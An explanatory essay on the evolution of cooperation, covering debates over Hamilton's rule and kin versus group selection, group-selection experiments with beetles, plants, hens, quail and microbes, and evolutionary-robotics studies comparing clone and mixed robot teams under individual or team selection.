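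A cooperator therefore has a fitness of 2 with another cooperator and 0 with a free-rider. A free-rider has a fitness of 2 with a cooperator and 1 with another free-rider. Let relatedness be 1/4, and let *p* be the share of cooperators. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability 1/4 + 3*p*/4, and a free-rider meets a cooperator with probability 3*p*/4. Average fitness is 0.5 + 1.5*p* for cooperators and 1 + 0.75*p* for free-riders, so cooperation spreads only when *p* is above 2/3.

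To apply Hamilton's rule, somebody has to choose a single *b* and a single *c*. The usual method is regression, which finds the straight-line formula that best predicts fitness from an individual's own behaviour and its partner's. For this example it gives:

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Free-rider's fitness | Regression c | Regression b | rb − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 0.68 | 1.32 | −0.35 |
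| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.375 | 0.50 | 1.50 | −0.125 |
| 0.8 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 0.32 | 1.68 | +0.10 |

The last column always equals the cooperator's fitness minus the free-rider's, so the rule cannot fail. But *b* and *c* change with the share of cooperators, even though the rules of the game stay the same. Cooperating lowers an individual's fitness by 1 when its partner is a free-rider and by 0 when its partner is a cooperator, so no individual loses the 0.32 given as *c* in the last row.

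The other, counterfactual method compares an individual's fitness if it cooperates with its fitness if it does not, and makes the same comparison for its partner's fitness. Averaged over the population, the cost in this game is 1 − *p* and the benefit is 1 + *p*. Hamilton's rule then predicts that cooperation spreads when *p* is above 0.6. This prediction is wrong at *p* = 0.64, where cooperators have an average fitness of 1.46 and free-riders 1.48.

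van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton’s rule be violated?*, explains the disagreement over the rule's generality by these two methods. With regression the rule always holds, and with counterfactual costs and benefits it can fail. Field biologists would have trouble catching such a failure in this game. A population at 0.64 soon falls below 0.6, where the rule is right again. Failures can persist at equilibrium when help has diminishing returns, because cooperators and free-riders may then coexist indefinitely.

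### A family of rules

van Veelen's 2025 paper proposes adding terms to the rule instead of letting *b* and *c* change. For the hunting game, one extra term is enough:

r × b + k × d > c

Here *b* and *c* are both 1, and *d* is the extra 1 that each partner gains when both cooperate. The new quantity *k* is the chance that a cooperator's partner also cooperates, 1/4 + 3*p*/4. Only *k* changes with the share of cooperators. The condition becomes 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.75*p* > 1, so *p* must exceed 2/3, which is correct. The biologist David Queller proposed this version in 1985, and van Veelen extended it to any number of terms, so it can also cover, for example, help whose effect grows with the square of the amount given.

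Van Veelen supports this with an argument about the simplest rule, which ignores partners and asks only whether cooperators have more offspring than free-riders. That rule, whose single coefficient is in the last column of the table, also always gives the right direction of selection. Nobody would use it to explain altruism, because at *p* = 0.8 it makes cooperating look like a trait that simply benefits its bearer by 0.10. A rule can therefore always get the direction right and still misdescribe the cause. He holds that the usual regression version of Hamilton's rule misdescribes the cause in the same way whenever partners' effects depend on each other.

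This is a sound objection to reading *b* and *c* as causes, but a weaker one to the equivalence of kin and group selection, because regression at the group level has the same problem. In the hunting game, pairs with zero or one cooperator have an average fitness of 1, and pairs with two have an average fitness of 2. The slope of a straight line fitted to those averages depends on how common each kind of pair is.

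van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent*, had argued that a simple model broke the equivalence. Individuals in that model carried a gene for cooperation but acted on it only some of the time. Birch and Marshall re-analysed it using each individual's inherited tendency to cooperate, and concluded that non-additive payoffs cause the same difficulty for both approaches. Both then need extra terms to separate the effects of behaviour on fitness from its inheritance.

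Van Veelen's commentary *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020) also separates kin selection from Hamilton's rule, which the debate had combined. Kin selection is a process in which relatives interact because of common descent. Hamilton's rule is a formula that may or may not describe a process correctly. With fixed costs and benefits, the formula can fail among siblings if the effect of one sibling's contribution depends on what the others contribute. It can also work among unrelated individuals if cooperators find one another by some means other than common descent and their contributions add up.

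### Reviewers and later replies

The journal *eLife* published its reviews of the 2025 paper. In their first assessment, the editors called the paper "valuable" and its analysis "convincing". The final version carries the labels "landmark" and "compelling".

The first reviewer accepted that the regression version leaves out real interactions. The reviewer also saw a possible step towards reconciliation, since one of the harshest critics of inclusive fitness was now proposing a version of it, but doubted that field biologists could estimate so many coefficients. They rarely estimate even *b* and *c*, and more often test whether cooperation is more common where relatedness is higher. Van Veelen agreed that such comparisons remain useful in many cases. He replied that researchers should find out which version fits which behaviour rather than keep testing whether Hamilton's rule holds, because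 with regression it must hold.

The second reviewer found the mathematics rigorous but disputed the language. Van Veelen's "generalized" form of the basic covariance equation applies only to cases that Price's original already covers. He conceded this but kept the name. The reviewer also objected to van Veelen's references to a "true" model behind a real population. In the reviewer's view, regression coefficients can simply describe one set of data, and they need statistical justification only when somebody uses them to predict or explain.

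The third reviewer rejected the paper, arguing that Hamilton's rule is already general and exact and that van Veelen had mistaken it for a linear approximation. Van Veelen replied that he had repeatedly said the rule always gives the right direction, and that the generality he claimed was in the choice of fitness models. The second reviewer agreed with him on this point. The third reviewer did not comment on the revision.

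In *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary for the same journal, Allen (2025) welcomed the new rule but noted that neither it nor the old one predicts the outcome of selection, because both regressions need the offspring numbers first. The advantage of the new, longer rule is that its coefficients can describe the interaction itself.

Defenders of inclusive fitness have also had to answer Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions, who proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which adds the effects an individual receives from its partners to those it causes. Wild and West reject this because it counts offspring twice. Their own definition uses regression coefficients and explicitly allows them to depend on the population's average behaviour. They assume from the start that social behaviour causes the differences in fitness, and use regression to represent that assumption. Van Veelen takes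 such changing coefficients as a sign that the model has left something out. So the two sides disagree about method, namely whether a formula should stay short and cover every case, or add terms until its coefficients stay constant.

Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, accepts that the criticisms undermine the regression version as a tool for prediction, but would keep it as a framework for organising research. On his account, the stricter idea of inclusive fitness as something an individual's behaviour causes is approximately right when selection is weak.

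### What counts as a group

Birch and Okasha reported in 2014 that most social evolutionists seemed to accept the equivalence of kin and group selection (quoted in Wilson 2017, *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*). Sober and Wilson accept it too, but they deny that it makes group selection redundant.

In *Master Class*, a published conversation with Birch, Wilson gives the example of a family of siblings, half of whom carry a rare gene for altruism. Suppose each altruist loses 1 unit of fitness and gives its siblings a total of 3. An altruist receives 1.5 on average from its siblings, for a net gain of 0.5, so the gene spreads, as Hamilton's rule predicts. But a selfish sibling in the same family receives 1.5 and loses nothing, so altruists do worse than selfish individuals within the family. Their gene spreads only because almost all other selfish individuals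 live in families without altruists.

Sober and Wilson use the term "averaging fallacy" for averaging fitness over all groups and treating the result as evidence against group selection. They are right that the average is not evidence against it, because the average already includes the differences between groups. But this does not show that selection between groups is the real explanation and relatedness a distraction. Birch objects to Wilson's claim that Hamilton's rule "obscures" the role of groups, because one could equally say that the group version obscures relatedness, cost and benefit.

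Okasha has argued that equal totals show only that the two divisions are formally equivalent, and that one may still represent the causes better. For the two herds of zebras, the kin division is clearly better, because it correctly attributes the whole change to each animal's own speed and the group division does not. In the splitting model, however, groups fill up, divide and displace one another, and a description that mentions only individuals and their relatives leaves those events implicit.

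Birch would therefore stop applying the names "kin selection" and "group selection" to everything the mathematics can cover. He places populations on two scales. *K* measures relatedness across the whole genome between genuine kin, and *G* measures how stable and clearly bounded the groups are. The cells of an animal's body score high on both. Siblings that recognise and help one another while living apart would score high only on *K*, and unrelated animals that share a nest for life would score high only on *G*. Altruism can also evolve with almost no group structure, as when two individuals with correlated genes meet only once.

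Wilson would call even that pair a trait-group. He defends this broad definition by arguing that the problem group selection was meant to solve arises in brief encounters as well as in lasting colonies. This part of the dispute is about words, and each definition has a use. Wilson's covers every case of altruism, while Birch's separates cases that may differ in their consequences, such as whether groups can turn into new organisms. "Kin" can also be defined narrowly or broadly. Van Veelen accepts both restricting the word to genetic relatives and extending it to people who share an idea because they learned it from the same person.

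Even after biologists agree on definitions, they have to measure how far offspring disperse, whether groups compete with neighbours or distant groups, and whether contributions add up or interact. They can't settle these questions of fact with either division of the Price equation. Birch and Wilson disagree about one such question in human evolution. Wilson thinks that early human groups of relatives and non-relatives became highly cooperative by suppressing bullies, and that selection between cultural groups later shaped large societies. Birch doubts that human groups are stable and well-bounded enough for this today, or that they were in the Pleistocene.

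## Experiments that select groups of living organisms

An experimenter can test whether selection between groups changes a population by choosing some groups to start new ones and discarding the rest. The American biologist Michael Wade did this with the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* and published the results in 1976 and 1977.

### Flour beetles

Wade started each group with 16 adult beetles in a container of flour and counted the adults 37 days later. In some lines, Wade founded the next groups with beetles from the groups that had the most adults, and in others with beetles from the groups that had the fewest. A group's fitness was the number of daughter groups it produced (MLS2). After nine rounds, groups averaged 178 adults in the lines selected for large size and 20 in the lines selected for small size, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division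 of Labor*.

For comparison, Wade kept two other kinds of lines. In the first, every group founded exactly one new group, so selection could act only inside groups. In the second, chance decided which groups reproduced. Group sizes also fell in the first kind, so selection for large groups was working against selection among individuals.

Flour beetles eat one another's eggs, which feeds the cannibal but shrinks the group. Binghamton University's *Beyond ‘survival’ of the fittest* (2026) reports that egg cannibalism evolved in the lines selected for small groups. Wynne-Edwards had expected group selection to produce animals that limit their breeding. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, an essay on a discussion forum, uses the beetles to argue that this expectation was wishful. The experiment selected for small groups regardless of how they became small, so it could favor egg cannibalism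 as well as restrained breeding.

### Selecting plants at two levels at once

The biologist Charles Goodnight separated group selection from individual selection more fully in a 1985 experiment with thale cress. His later review, *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight 2005), describes the design. Each treatment had nine populations of 16 plants. For group selection, he kept the three populations with the largest average leaf area, the three with the smallest, or three at random, and each founded three new populations. For individual selection, he kept eight plants from each surviving population by one of the same three rules. Combining every group rule with every individual rule gave nine treatments, so he could measure the effect of group selection whether or not individual selection opposed it.

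Group selection changed leaf area, but *Experimental studies of group selection* reports that selecting individual plants with large leaves produced plants with smaller ones. Similarly, selecting individual beetles that readily emigrated produced lines with lower emigration rates. Both traits depended on interactions among individuals. A plant may have the largest leaves in its dish partly because it suppresses its neighbours, and its offspring suppress one another when they are grown together.

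### Laying hens

The same problem matters commercially for hens, which may peck their cage-mates to death. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began selecting White Leghorns for life in shared cages. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir explains that he housed hens with the same father together and selected or rejected each family as a whole. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* reports that egg production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen, partly because more hens survived.

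The unselected hens lived alone, so they could not show whether mortality in shared cages would have fallen without selection, for example through better care. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, therefore compared the selected stock, after seven generations of selection, with unselected hens and a commercial strain. They kept birds from each stock, all with intact beaks, both alone and in cages of twelve. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, recall that the group-selected hens kept near-perfect plumage and rarely died, while individually selected hens pecked feathers, killed more cage-mates and laid fewer eggs.

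The 1996 selection programme had one selected line and an unselected control, but popular accounts, including Binghamton University's, also describe a parallel line that Muir bred from the best layer in each cage, which produced hyper-aggressive hens. Muir and colleagues do say that individual selection from the same base population worsened survival, but the published figures for the gain under group selection are much clearer than those for the harm under individual selection.

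Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can lower egg production, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose hens live in cages of nine, and each hen in an all-peaceful cage lays 200 eggs a year. An aggressive hen lays 20 more because she takes extra food, but each of her eight cage-mates lays 10 fewer. If she lives with eight peaceful hens, she lays 220 eggs and they lay 190 each, so a breeder who picks the top layer picks her. In a cage of nine aggressive hens, each gains 20 eggs but loses 80, so she lays 140. A breeder who compares whole cages would choose the peaceful hens.

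### Indirect genetic effects

Geneticists call the influence of one individual's genes on another's traits an indirect genetic effect. *Phenotypic and Evolutionary Consequences of Social Behaviours* (Trubenová and Hager, 2012) gives maternal care as a standard case, since a mother's genes can affect her offspring's body size through the care she provides. The aggressive hen above has a direct effect of +20 on her own laying and an indirect effect of −10 on each cage-mate's.

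Muir and colleagues measured such effects in Japanese quail, which also fight and cannibalise one another. They raised the birds in cages of 16 and selected for weight at 43 days, counting a bird that died earlier as weighing zero. One line lived in cages of half-siblings and the other in cages where no two birds had the same father. In both lines the breeders selected individual birds using an estimate of genetic merit based partly on relatives' weights. When relatives shared a cage, this estimate also partly reflected how well the whole cage did.

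Housing relatives together made selection about ten times as effective. Weight rose by 1.30 g per round of selection in the half-sibling line and by 0.13 g in the other. Mortality was 6.6% in the half-sibling line and 8.5% in the other.

A short calculation explains most of the difference. Let *D* be the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight and *S* their effect on the weight of each cage-mate. In a cage of *n* birds, one bird's genes change the cage's total weight by

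T = D + (n − 1)S

Average weight rises under selection only if heavy birds tend to have a high *T*. The covariance between a bird's own weight and its *T* is

Var(D) + (n − 1)Cov(D, S) + r(n − 1)[Cov(D, S) + (n − 1)Var(S)]

where *r* is the relatedness between cage-mates. The estimates for the quail were 24.6 for Var(*D*), 1.04 for Var(*S*) and −1.2 for Cov(*D*, *S*). The negative covariance means that genes that make a bird heavier tend to make its cage-mates lighter. With *n* = 16, the expression comes to 6.6 + 216*r*. It is 6.6 for unrelated cage-mates and 60.6 for half-siblings, for whom *r* is 1/4, so it is about nine times as large. (This is only a rough check on the experiment, because the breeders selected on estimated merit and not on weight alone.)

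By the same formula, choosing the heaviest quail can produce lighter offspring. This would have happened with unrelated birds if Cov(*D*, *S*) had been −2 instead of −1.2, because the covariance would have been 24.6 − 30, or −5.4. Relatedness among cage-mates counteracts this effect because a bird that harms its cage-mates then tends to live with birds that harm it.

Indirect effects also increase the variation that selection can act on. In the quail, the variance of *T* is 222.6, while the variance of weight itself, among birds with unrelated cage-mates, is only about 165. *T* varies so much because each bird's small effect on a cage-mate applies to 15 of them. Muir and colleagues get an initial heritability above 1 when they compare the hens' response with the strength of selection on their parents. Heritability normally cannot exceed 1, because it is the share of variation that is due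 to genes. They suggest that hidden variation in these social effects was responsible.

Selecting whole families leaves few families to breed from, which increases inbreeding. Muir and colleagues calculated that giving the group's performance 20% of the weight in each selection decision would produce nearly the best possible response. Breeders could then keep individuals from more families.

### Why the responses exceeded early predictions

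All twelve sets of laboratory experiments in Goodnight's 2005 review found a significant response to group selection, usually larger than the early models suggested. He gives two main reasons. In most early models, all the survivors mixed before forming new groups, while Wade founded each new group from a single parent group, so differences could build up over generations. The models also assumed that the effects of genes simply add up.

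Goodnight had tested the second assumption in 1990 with communities of two flour beetle species. He selected whole communities for a higher or lower population size or emigration rate in one species, and then took the communities apart:

| What he measured | Emigration rate | Population size |
|---|---|---|
| Selected communities left intact | High and low lines differed | High and low lines differed |
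| Each selected species alone | No difference | No difference |
| Each selected species with an unselected strain of the other | High and low lines differed | No difference |

The response in emigration required the other species to be present, but not the particular strain that the selected species had evolved with. The response in population size did require that strain, so it depended on a combination of genes in two species. Selection on individuals could not have preserved such a combination, because no individual carries the genes of both species.

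Interactions between individuals can also make groups differ more in behaviour than in genes. In the model of Trubenová and Hager, one animal's aggression provokes aggression in others, which feeds back on the first. Groups with similar genes can therefore develop very different levels of aggression, which increases the scope for selection between them.

Groups may not respond to selection, however. Dimond (2014), in *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, selected groups of five female *Nasonia* wasps for the number of adult offspring per host. He predicted an increase because his design resembled Wade's, but the average number did not rise, and only the sex ratio changed. Dimond points out that under some definitions five wasps in a vial are not a group, in which case the experiment did not test group selection. If they are a group, the result is a counterexample to the claim that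 groups in the laboratory always respond.

### Microbes and imposed life cycles

Experimenters who select groups of microbes have to decide how a group reproduces. William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and a colleague reported in 2000 that they had selected whole soil communities by growing mustard plants in them. They started each new set of pots with soil from the pots with the largest plants, or the smallest, while the plants' genes stayed the same. In a parallel experiment, they selected pond water for acidity. According to Science News' *Lab ecosystems show signs of evolving*, the differences between lines grew, shrank and grew again. Wilson thought this was normal for diverging complex systems, but the biologist Douglas Stoner questioned how long the differences would last.

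Selection on yeast produced a steadier change. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, by Marín, Clark and colleagues, summarises experiments that selected clusters of yeast cells for size. After 600 rounds of selection over about a year, yeast growing without oxygen had formed clusters that were visible to the naked eye and about 20,000 times larger than at the start.

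Differences in life cycle probably explain much of this contrast. A yeast cluster grows from cells that stay attached after dividing, and pieces that break off start new clusters. The cells in a cluster are therefore clones, *R* is close to 1, and a daughter cluster inherits its parent's traits. A soil sample contains many species whose proportions can shift in every pot, so a daughter community may not resemble its parent. The experimenter also keeps the soil communities separate and determines when they reproduce, so the microbes did not have to evolve ways to do either.

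Natural environments might partly replace the experimenter's apparatus. In simulations by Jones and colleagues, altruistic microbes took up nutrients 2% more slowly than selfish ones but lowered the whole group's death rate. With plentiful nutrients, a lone altruist took over its group in about 4 of 100,000 runs, compared with 600 for a mutant with no disadvantage. With a tenth of the nutrients, groups were so small that chance mattered more than the 2% disadvantage, and the figures rose to 4,400 and 5,800. Selfish mutants could still take back such a group, but altruism persisted if patchy nutrients divided the population into groups that occasionally mixed. The simulations show that an environment could impose a suitable life cycle without anyone building an apparatus, but they do not show how many natural environments do.

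### Measuring selection in the field

Biologists who cannot choose which groups reproduce can use contextual analysis, the alternative to the Price equation mentioned in the first section. They measure a trait *z* in each individual, the average *Z* of that trait in its group, and the individual's fitness *w*. They then find the values that best fit

w = a + β₁z + β₂Z

The coefficient β₁ measures selection on the individual's own trait with the group held fixed, and β₂ measures the effect of the group. In the public-goods game, β₁ is −1 and β₂ is 5.

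The results of contextual analysis can differ sharply from those of the Price equation. If every group produces the same number of offspring and larger individuals get a larger share, the Price equation shows no selection between groups, because their output is equal. Contextual analysis shows individual selection for size and equally strong group selection against it, because any individual does worse among larger companions.

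A field study found almost exactly this pattern. In 1995 Lori Stevens, Goodnight and a colleague published measurements of wild jewelweed, *Impatiens capensis*, which grows in continuous stands without separate groups. Plants more than 25 cm away had little influence on a plant's fitness, so the researchers treated the neighbours within that distance as its group. Larger plants survived better and produced more open flowers, and their neighbours' size had no significant effect on either. Larger plants also produced more closed, self-pollinating flowers, but having large neighbours reduced the number by about as much. Goodnight connects this with the farming rule that a field's yield stays much the same over a wide range of planting densities.

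This is good evidence that neighbours compete, but whether it is group selection depends on the definition. The regression also cannot rule out shared causes. Fertile soil, for example, would make a plant and its neighbours large together, which could hide some of the harm they do one another. The regression measures selection within one generation, and even strong selection produces no lasting change if offspring do not inherit the trait or if groups do not pass on their make-up. In 2005 Goodnight wrote that nobody had yet tested experimentally whether multilevel selection in nature produces lasting change.

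### The review of 280 studies

Marín and colleagues set out to refute the view that multilevel selection lacks empirical support. In January 2025 they searched the Scopus database for articles that used the terms "multilevel selection" or "group selection", and found 2,950. Removing articles on unrelated subjects left 1,829, and removing models, reviews and opinion pieces left 414. They then excluded 166 articles that called group selection only a possible or plausible explanation. A further search added 32, bringing the total to 280, with 180 laboratory experiments and 100 field studies.

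Because of these steps, 280 is a count of studies, not a success rate. To count as "support", a study only had to explicitly measure selection at more than one level, even if selection on individuals was stronger. The definition also includes any case in which a group's composition affects its members' reproduction, so many studies of indirect genetic effects qualify even if no group founds another. The 280 include 19 psychology experiments, but the rules excluded Lewontin's work on the *t* allele in house mice because its conclusions about groups came from simulations.

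Marín and colleagues expect that studies finding no selection above the individual often went unpublished. Their review is also not independent of the field it assesses. Wade co-wrote it, and in Indiana University's announcement he describes it as a survey of research that grew out of his and his students' experiments.

The review's most informative part is a comparison of 25 field studies that used contextual analysis, 19 of which reported usable coefficients for body size or a similar trait. Selection on groups was stronger than selection on individuals in some studies and weaker in others, and the two sometimes acted in the same direction. The abstract describes the strength of selection as comparable across levels, but the discussion lists ten studies in which individual selection was stronger. The review therefore shows that biologists have often detected effects of group composition,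 in organisms from water striders to humans, but not that these effects usually outweigh individual selection.

### Cultural groups

Thirty of the 280 studies concern humans, whose groups differ more in culture than in genes because migrants can adopt local customs. Kline, Waring and Salerno (2017), in *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science*, argue that selection between groups can therefore spread costly customs, such as sparing female animals when hunting so that the herd recovers. They require evidence that the custom varies between groups, affects how the groups fare and spreads for that reason, since a useful custom could have arisen in other ways. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* accepts that cultural groups compete, but doubts that people simply conform to their group's norms and punish anyone who breaks them. It argues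 that people often design and change norms out of self-interest, which frequently coincides with the group's interest, especially during conflict. Both explanations predict cooperative groups, so evidence of how a custom began and why others copied it is more useful for telling them apart than evidence that the custom helps the group.

### From the laboratory to nature

The beetle and hen experiments refute the claim that selection between groups is too weak in principle to change a population. They cannot show how often it is strong in nature, because the experimenters created the conditions that favour it by keeping groups separate, preventing losing groups from reproducing and often filling each group with relatives. Muir and colleagues note that most biologists consider this combination rare in the wild. They think weaker forms of multilevel selection may be common, since in their calculations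 a modest weight on the group was enough. To test that, biologists would have to measure migration, relatedness and the inheritance of group traits in a wild population and follow it for several generations.

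## Robot teams selected as individuals or as teams

Muir could house related hens together, but not identical ones. A programmer who evolves robots in a simulator can fill a team with exact copies or with unrelated robots, and can separately choose whether to score each robot or the whole team. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) tried all four combinations in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*.

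In this work, a robot's genome is a string of bits that sets the connection strengths of a small neural network, which turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. The robots do not learn during a trial, so any improvement comes from the evolutionary outer loop. Waibel and colleagues surveyed earlier projects and found that most used teams of clones and selected whole teams, and that few explicitly discussed the level of selection.

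### Four selection procedures

Each generation consisted of 100 teams of ten robots. In a homogeneous team, or clone team, all ten robots carry the same genome, so a generation contains 100 different genomes. In a heterogeneous team, or mixed team, every robot has its own genome, which makes 1,000. The program picked parents with a probability proportional to their score, and built the next generation in one of four ways:

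- **Clones, individual selection:** For each new team, the program picks two robots by their own scores, combines their genomes into one, mutates it and makes ten copies.
- **Clones, team selection:** It does the same with the genomes of two teams, picked by their total scores.
- **Mixed, individual selection:** For each new robot, it picks two robots by their own scores, then combines and mutates their genomes.
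- **Mixed, team selection:** For each new robot, it picks two teams by their total scores and takes a random member of each as a parent.

Parents exchanged parts of their genomes in only 5% of cases. Mutation flipped each of the 256 bits in a genome with a probability of 5%, so it changed about 13 bits per genome on average.

Under the last procedure, the ten members of a new team can have parents from as many as twenty old teams, so team fitness here is fitness in the MLS1 sense.

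### Three foraging tasks

The robots searched a simulated arena 50 cm square for tokens and pushed them to a strip along one wall. One robot could move a small token, but a large one took at least two. There were three versions of the task:

- **Small tokens only:** Each of six small tokens gave 1 point to the robot that brought it in.
- **Large tokens only:** Each of four large tokens gave 1 point to every member of the team, including those that had not helped.
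- **Both kinds:** The arena held six small and four large tokens, with the same points.

The last version is a social dilemma. A robot gets one point for a large token no matter who pushes it, but gets one point for a small token only if it pushes the token itself. Yet a large token is worth ten points to the team, and a small token is worth only one.

Every team had ten three-minute trials per generation. Waibel and colleagues ran each combination of task and procedure 20 times for 300 generations, then tested the best team from each run another 1,000 times.

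| | Small tokens only | Large tokens only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, individual selection | Middle | Best | Best |
| Clones, team selection | Middle | Best | Best |
| Mixed, individual selection | Best | Lower | Lower, mostly small tokens |
| Mixed, team selection | Worst | Lower | Lower, mostly large tokens |

Mixed teams under individual selection came close to the maximum score when no cooperation was necessary. Clone teams did better in tasks that required cooperation, and in the task with only large tokens, their best scores were up to 70% higher than those of mixed teams.

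In the task with both small and large tokens, mixed teams had similar scores under individual and team selection but behaved very differently. Under individual selection, the robots collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. Under team selection, they collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones, as the clones did.

### Why the level made no difference to clones

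Clone teams did equally well under individual and team selection in all three tasks. Clones have an *R* of 1, so there are no genetic differences within the team for selection to act on. If one clone outscores another, the difference comes from luck, such as starting near a token, and copying either robot passes on the same genome.

The selection rule made selecting robots individually equivalent to selecting them as teams. When a robot's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, the combined chance of ten clones is proportional to their total, which is the team's score. Other rules could break this equivalence. Suppose one genome lets a single robot collect four tokens while it blocks its nine teammates, and another lets ten robots collect an average of half a token each. The second team has the higher total, 5 to 4, but a program that copied only the top-scoring robots would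 select the first genome.

Waibel and colleagues checked this by copying only the top 30%, and again found no significant difference in any task. This is likely because each robot's score was averaged over ten trials from random starting positions, which would have evened out the luck of individual clones.

### Weak robots in good teams

Mixed teams under team selection did worst when there were only small tokens, although no robot had any reason to free-ride. Waibel and colleagues attribute this to inefficient selection. The program copies or passes over all of a team's genomes together, so it can pass over good genomes in bad teams and copy bad ones in good teams.

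Team selection favors a better robot much less strongly than individual selection does. Suppose an average robot collects half a token per trial, so an average team of ten collects five. A better robot collects a whole token without taking any from its teammates. Under individual selection, its chance of becoming a parent is twice the average. Under team selection, its team scores 5.5 instead of 5, so its chance is only 10% higher than average. Its nine teammates get the same 10% advantage, however few tokens each of them collects.

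Relatedness (*R*) gives the same figure. It is 0.1 in random teams of ten, so selection between teams can act on only a tenth of the genetic variation.

### Counting genomes and crediting carriers

Mixed teams had another advantage in the task with small tokens, because they tested 1,000 genomes per generation and clone teams tested only 100, though each clone genome had 100 robot-trials instead of ten. Waibel and colleagues removed this difference by giving clone teams one trial instead of ten and cutting the mixed population to 100 robots, so that every condition tested 100 genomes ten times each. Mixed teams under individual selection then lost their advantage, while mixed teams under team selection still did worst. Individual selection had therefore won because it tested more genomes, not because teammates competed.

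In the two tasks with large tokens, testing equal numbers of genomes did not close the gap between clone and mixed teams. Waibel and colleagues then also gave 5 points for each large token to each of the two robots that carried it, instead of 1 point to all ten, so its value to the team stayed at 10. This solved the credit assignment problem of working out how much each member contributed to a shared result.

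With this change, mixed teams did better under individual selection than under team selection, but still not as well as clones. Waibel and colleagues suggest that a robot in a mixed team has to coordinate with nine different partners that change every generation, while a clone only has to coordinate with copies of itself. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

Another run showed that cooperation depended heavily on how points were awarded. Mixed teams evolved under individual selection in the arena with both kinds of token, and for 300 generations the carriers of a large token got 5 points each. The teams evolved to collect a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. Every member then went back to getting 1 point for each large token. By generation 500 the robots collected a larger share of the small tokens, and the team's score had fallen significantly. The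 average robot's score had also fallen, since the team's score is the sum of its members' scores. Some robots still pushed large tokens, probably because their simple networks could not reliably distinguish the two kinds.

Carriers can be credited only if someone can identify them. Floreano and Keller's *Methods for Artificial Evolution of Truly Cooperative Robots* describes small aircraft that had to form a radio network between rescue workers on the ground. The score was the amount of data the rescuers could exchange in 30 minutes, and it could not be divided among the aircraft. An aircraft that left to look for more rescuers could also lose out by not helping to maintain the existing link. The designers therefore used related controllers and selected whole teams. More recently, *SwarmCoDe* (2026) instead estimates a robot's contribution by replacing the robot and measuring the change in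 the swarm's performance.

### Artificial ants

Waibel and colleagues called pushing a large token altruistic because a robot that ignores large tokens always outscores its cooperating teammates. Weak altruism also meets that test. The two robots that push a large token get 1 point each, the same as each would get for a small one, so any cost to them must come from waiting for a partner and lining up to push. Cooperation declined after generation 300, which suggests that this cost was real, but the scoring rule does not guarantee it.

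In an earlier line of work, which began in 2003 with artificial ants, the scoring rule itself put helpers at a disadvantage. *Evolution of Altruistic Robots*, by Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, describes a version with 20 ants, four small food items and four large ones. The ants had no simulated bodies or neural networks. Three genes determined how readily each ant collected small items, called for help with large ones and answered other ants' calls. A small item gave 1.0 point to the ant that carried it, and a large one gave 0.8 to every ant. Two ants that carried a large item therefore each got 0.2 less than for a small one, while the other eighteen got 14.4 between them.

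Because the behaviours were ready-made, the researchers could count the altruists, which they defined as ants that ignored small items and worked only on large ones. In mixed teams under individual selection, altruists stayed below 10% of the population. They became much more common under the other three procedures, especially with team selection. Clone teams again scored higher than mixed teams, and the level of selection again made no significant difference to the clone teams' scores.

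Mixed teams under team selection had many altruists but scored no better than the selfish teams produced by individual selection. Floreano and colleagues think regrouping the ants every generation broke up combinations of individuals that worked well together. They regrouped the ants on purpose, because breeding within teams would soon have turned mixed teams into clone teams.

The poor results of team selection in mixed teams therefore apply to teams that dissolve after every generation. Wade's beetle groups, each descended from a single parent group, responded strongly to group selection. Neither the robot nor the ant experiments copied a successful mixed team whole.

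### Signalling robots

Floreano and colleagues also describe robots that could help one another by signalling. Ten robots shared an arena with a food source and a poison source, which looked the same from a distance. A robot could tell them apart only once it was on top of one, and it could then light up in blue for the others to see. Signalling at the food could lose a robot its place, because only eight robots fitted around the food and newcomers sometimes pushed others away.

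Each procedure had control runs in which the robots could not light up. Compared with these runs, the ability to signal raised performance by 7% to 17% under three procedures and lowered it by about 5% in mixed teams under individual selection. In clone teams under team selection, the robots evolved to signal food in 12 of the 20 runs and poison in the other eight. Signalling food worked better, but none of the populations that signalled poison switched to it, because changing only the signal or only the response would have ruined their existing communication.

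Clone teams with team selection are still the usual choice for such work. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) used them for pairs of robots that search for food and can send a one-bit signal. Giving robots the same interests removes the incentive to free-ride, but cooperation also needs to be useful, and these robots did not always communicate. When they had a compass that pointed to the food, they stopped using the signal. Without the compass, three runs in a small arena produced three different solutions that performed about equally well, and one of them did not use the signal.

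### Relatives, real robots and living animals

The 2009 experiment compared only clones and unrelated robots. Many animal groups, including the families of hens and quail in the previous section, lie between these extremes. A follow-up by Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, found that foraging robots' tendency to behave altruistically depended on their relatedness and on the costs and benefits of altruism. The review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* calls the result a quantitative confirmation of Hamilton's rule.

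In a simulation, the researcher can set the costs and benefits in advance, which makes it a more informative test of the rule than fitting the rule to offspring numbers afterwards, a method that van Veelen showed can never fail. The simulation still tests only whether the rule predicts what evolves under those settings. It cannot show which costs, benefits or degrees of relatedness real animals have.

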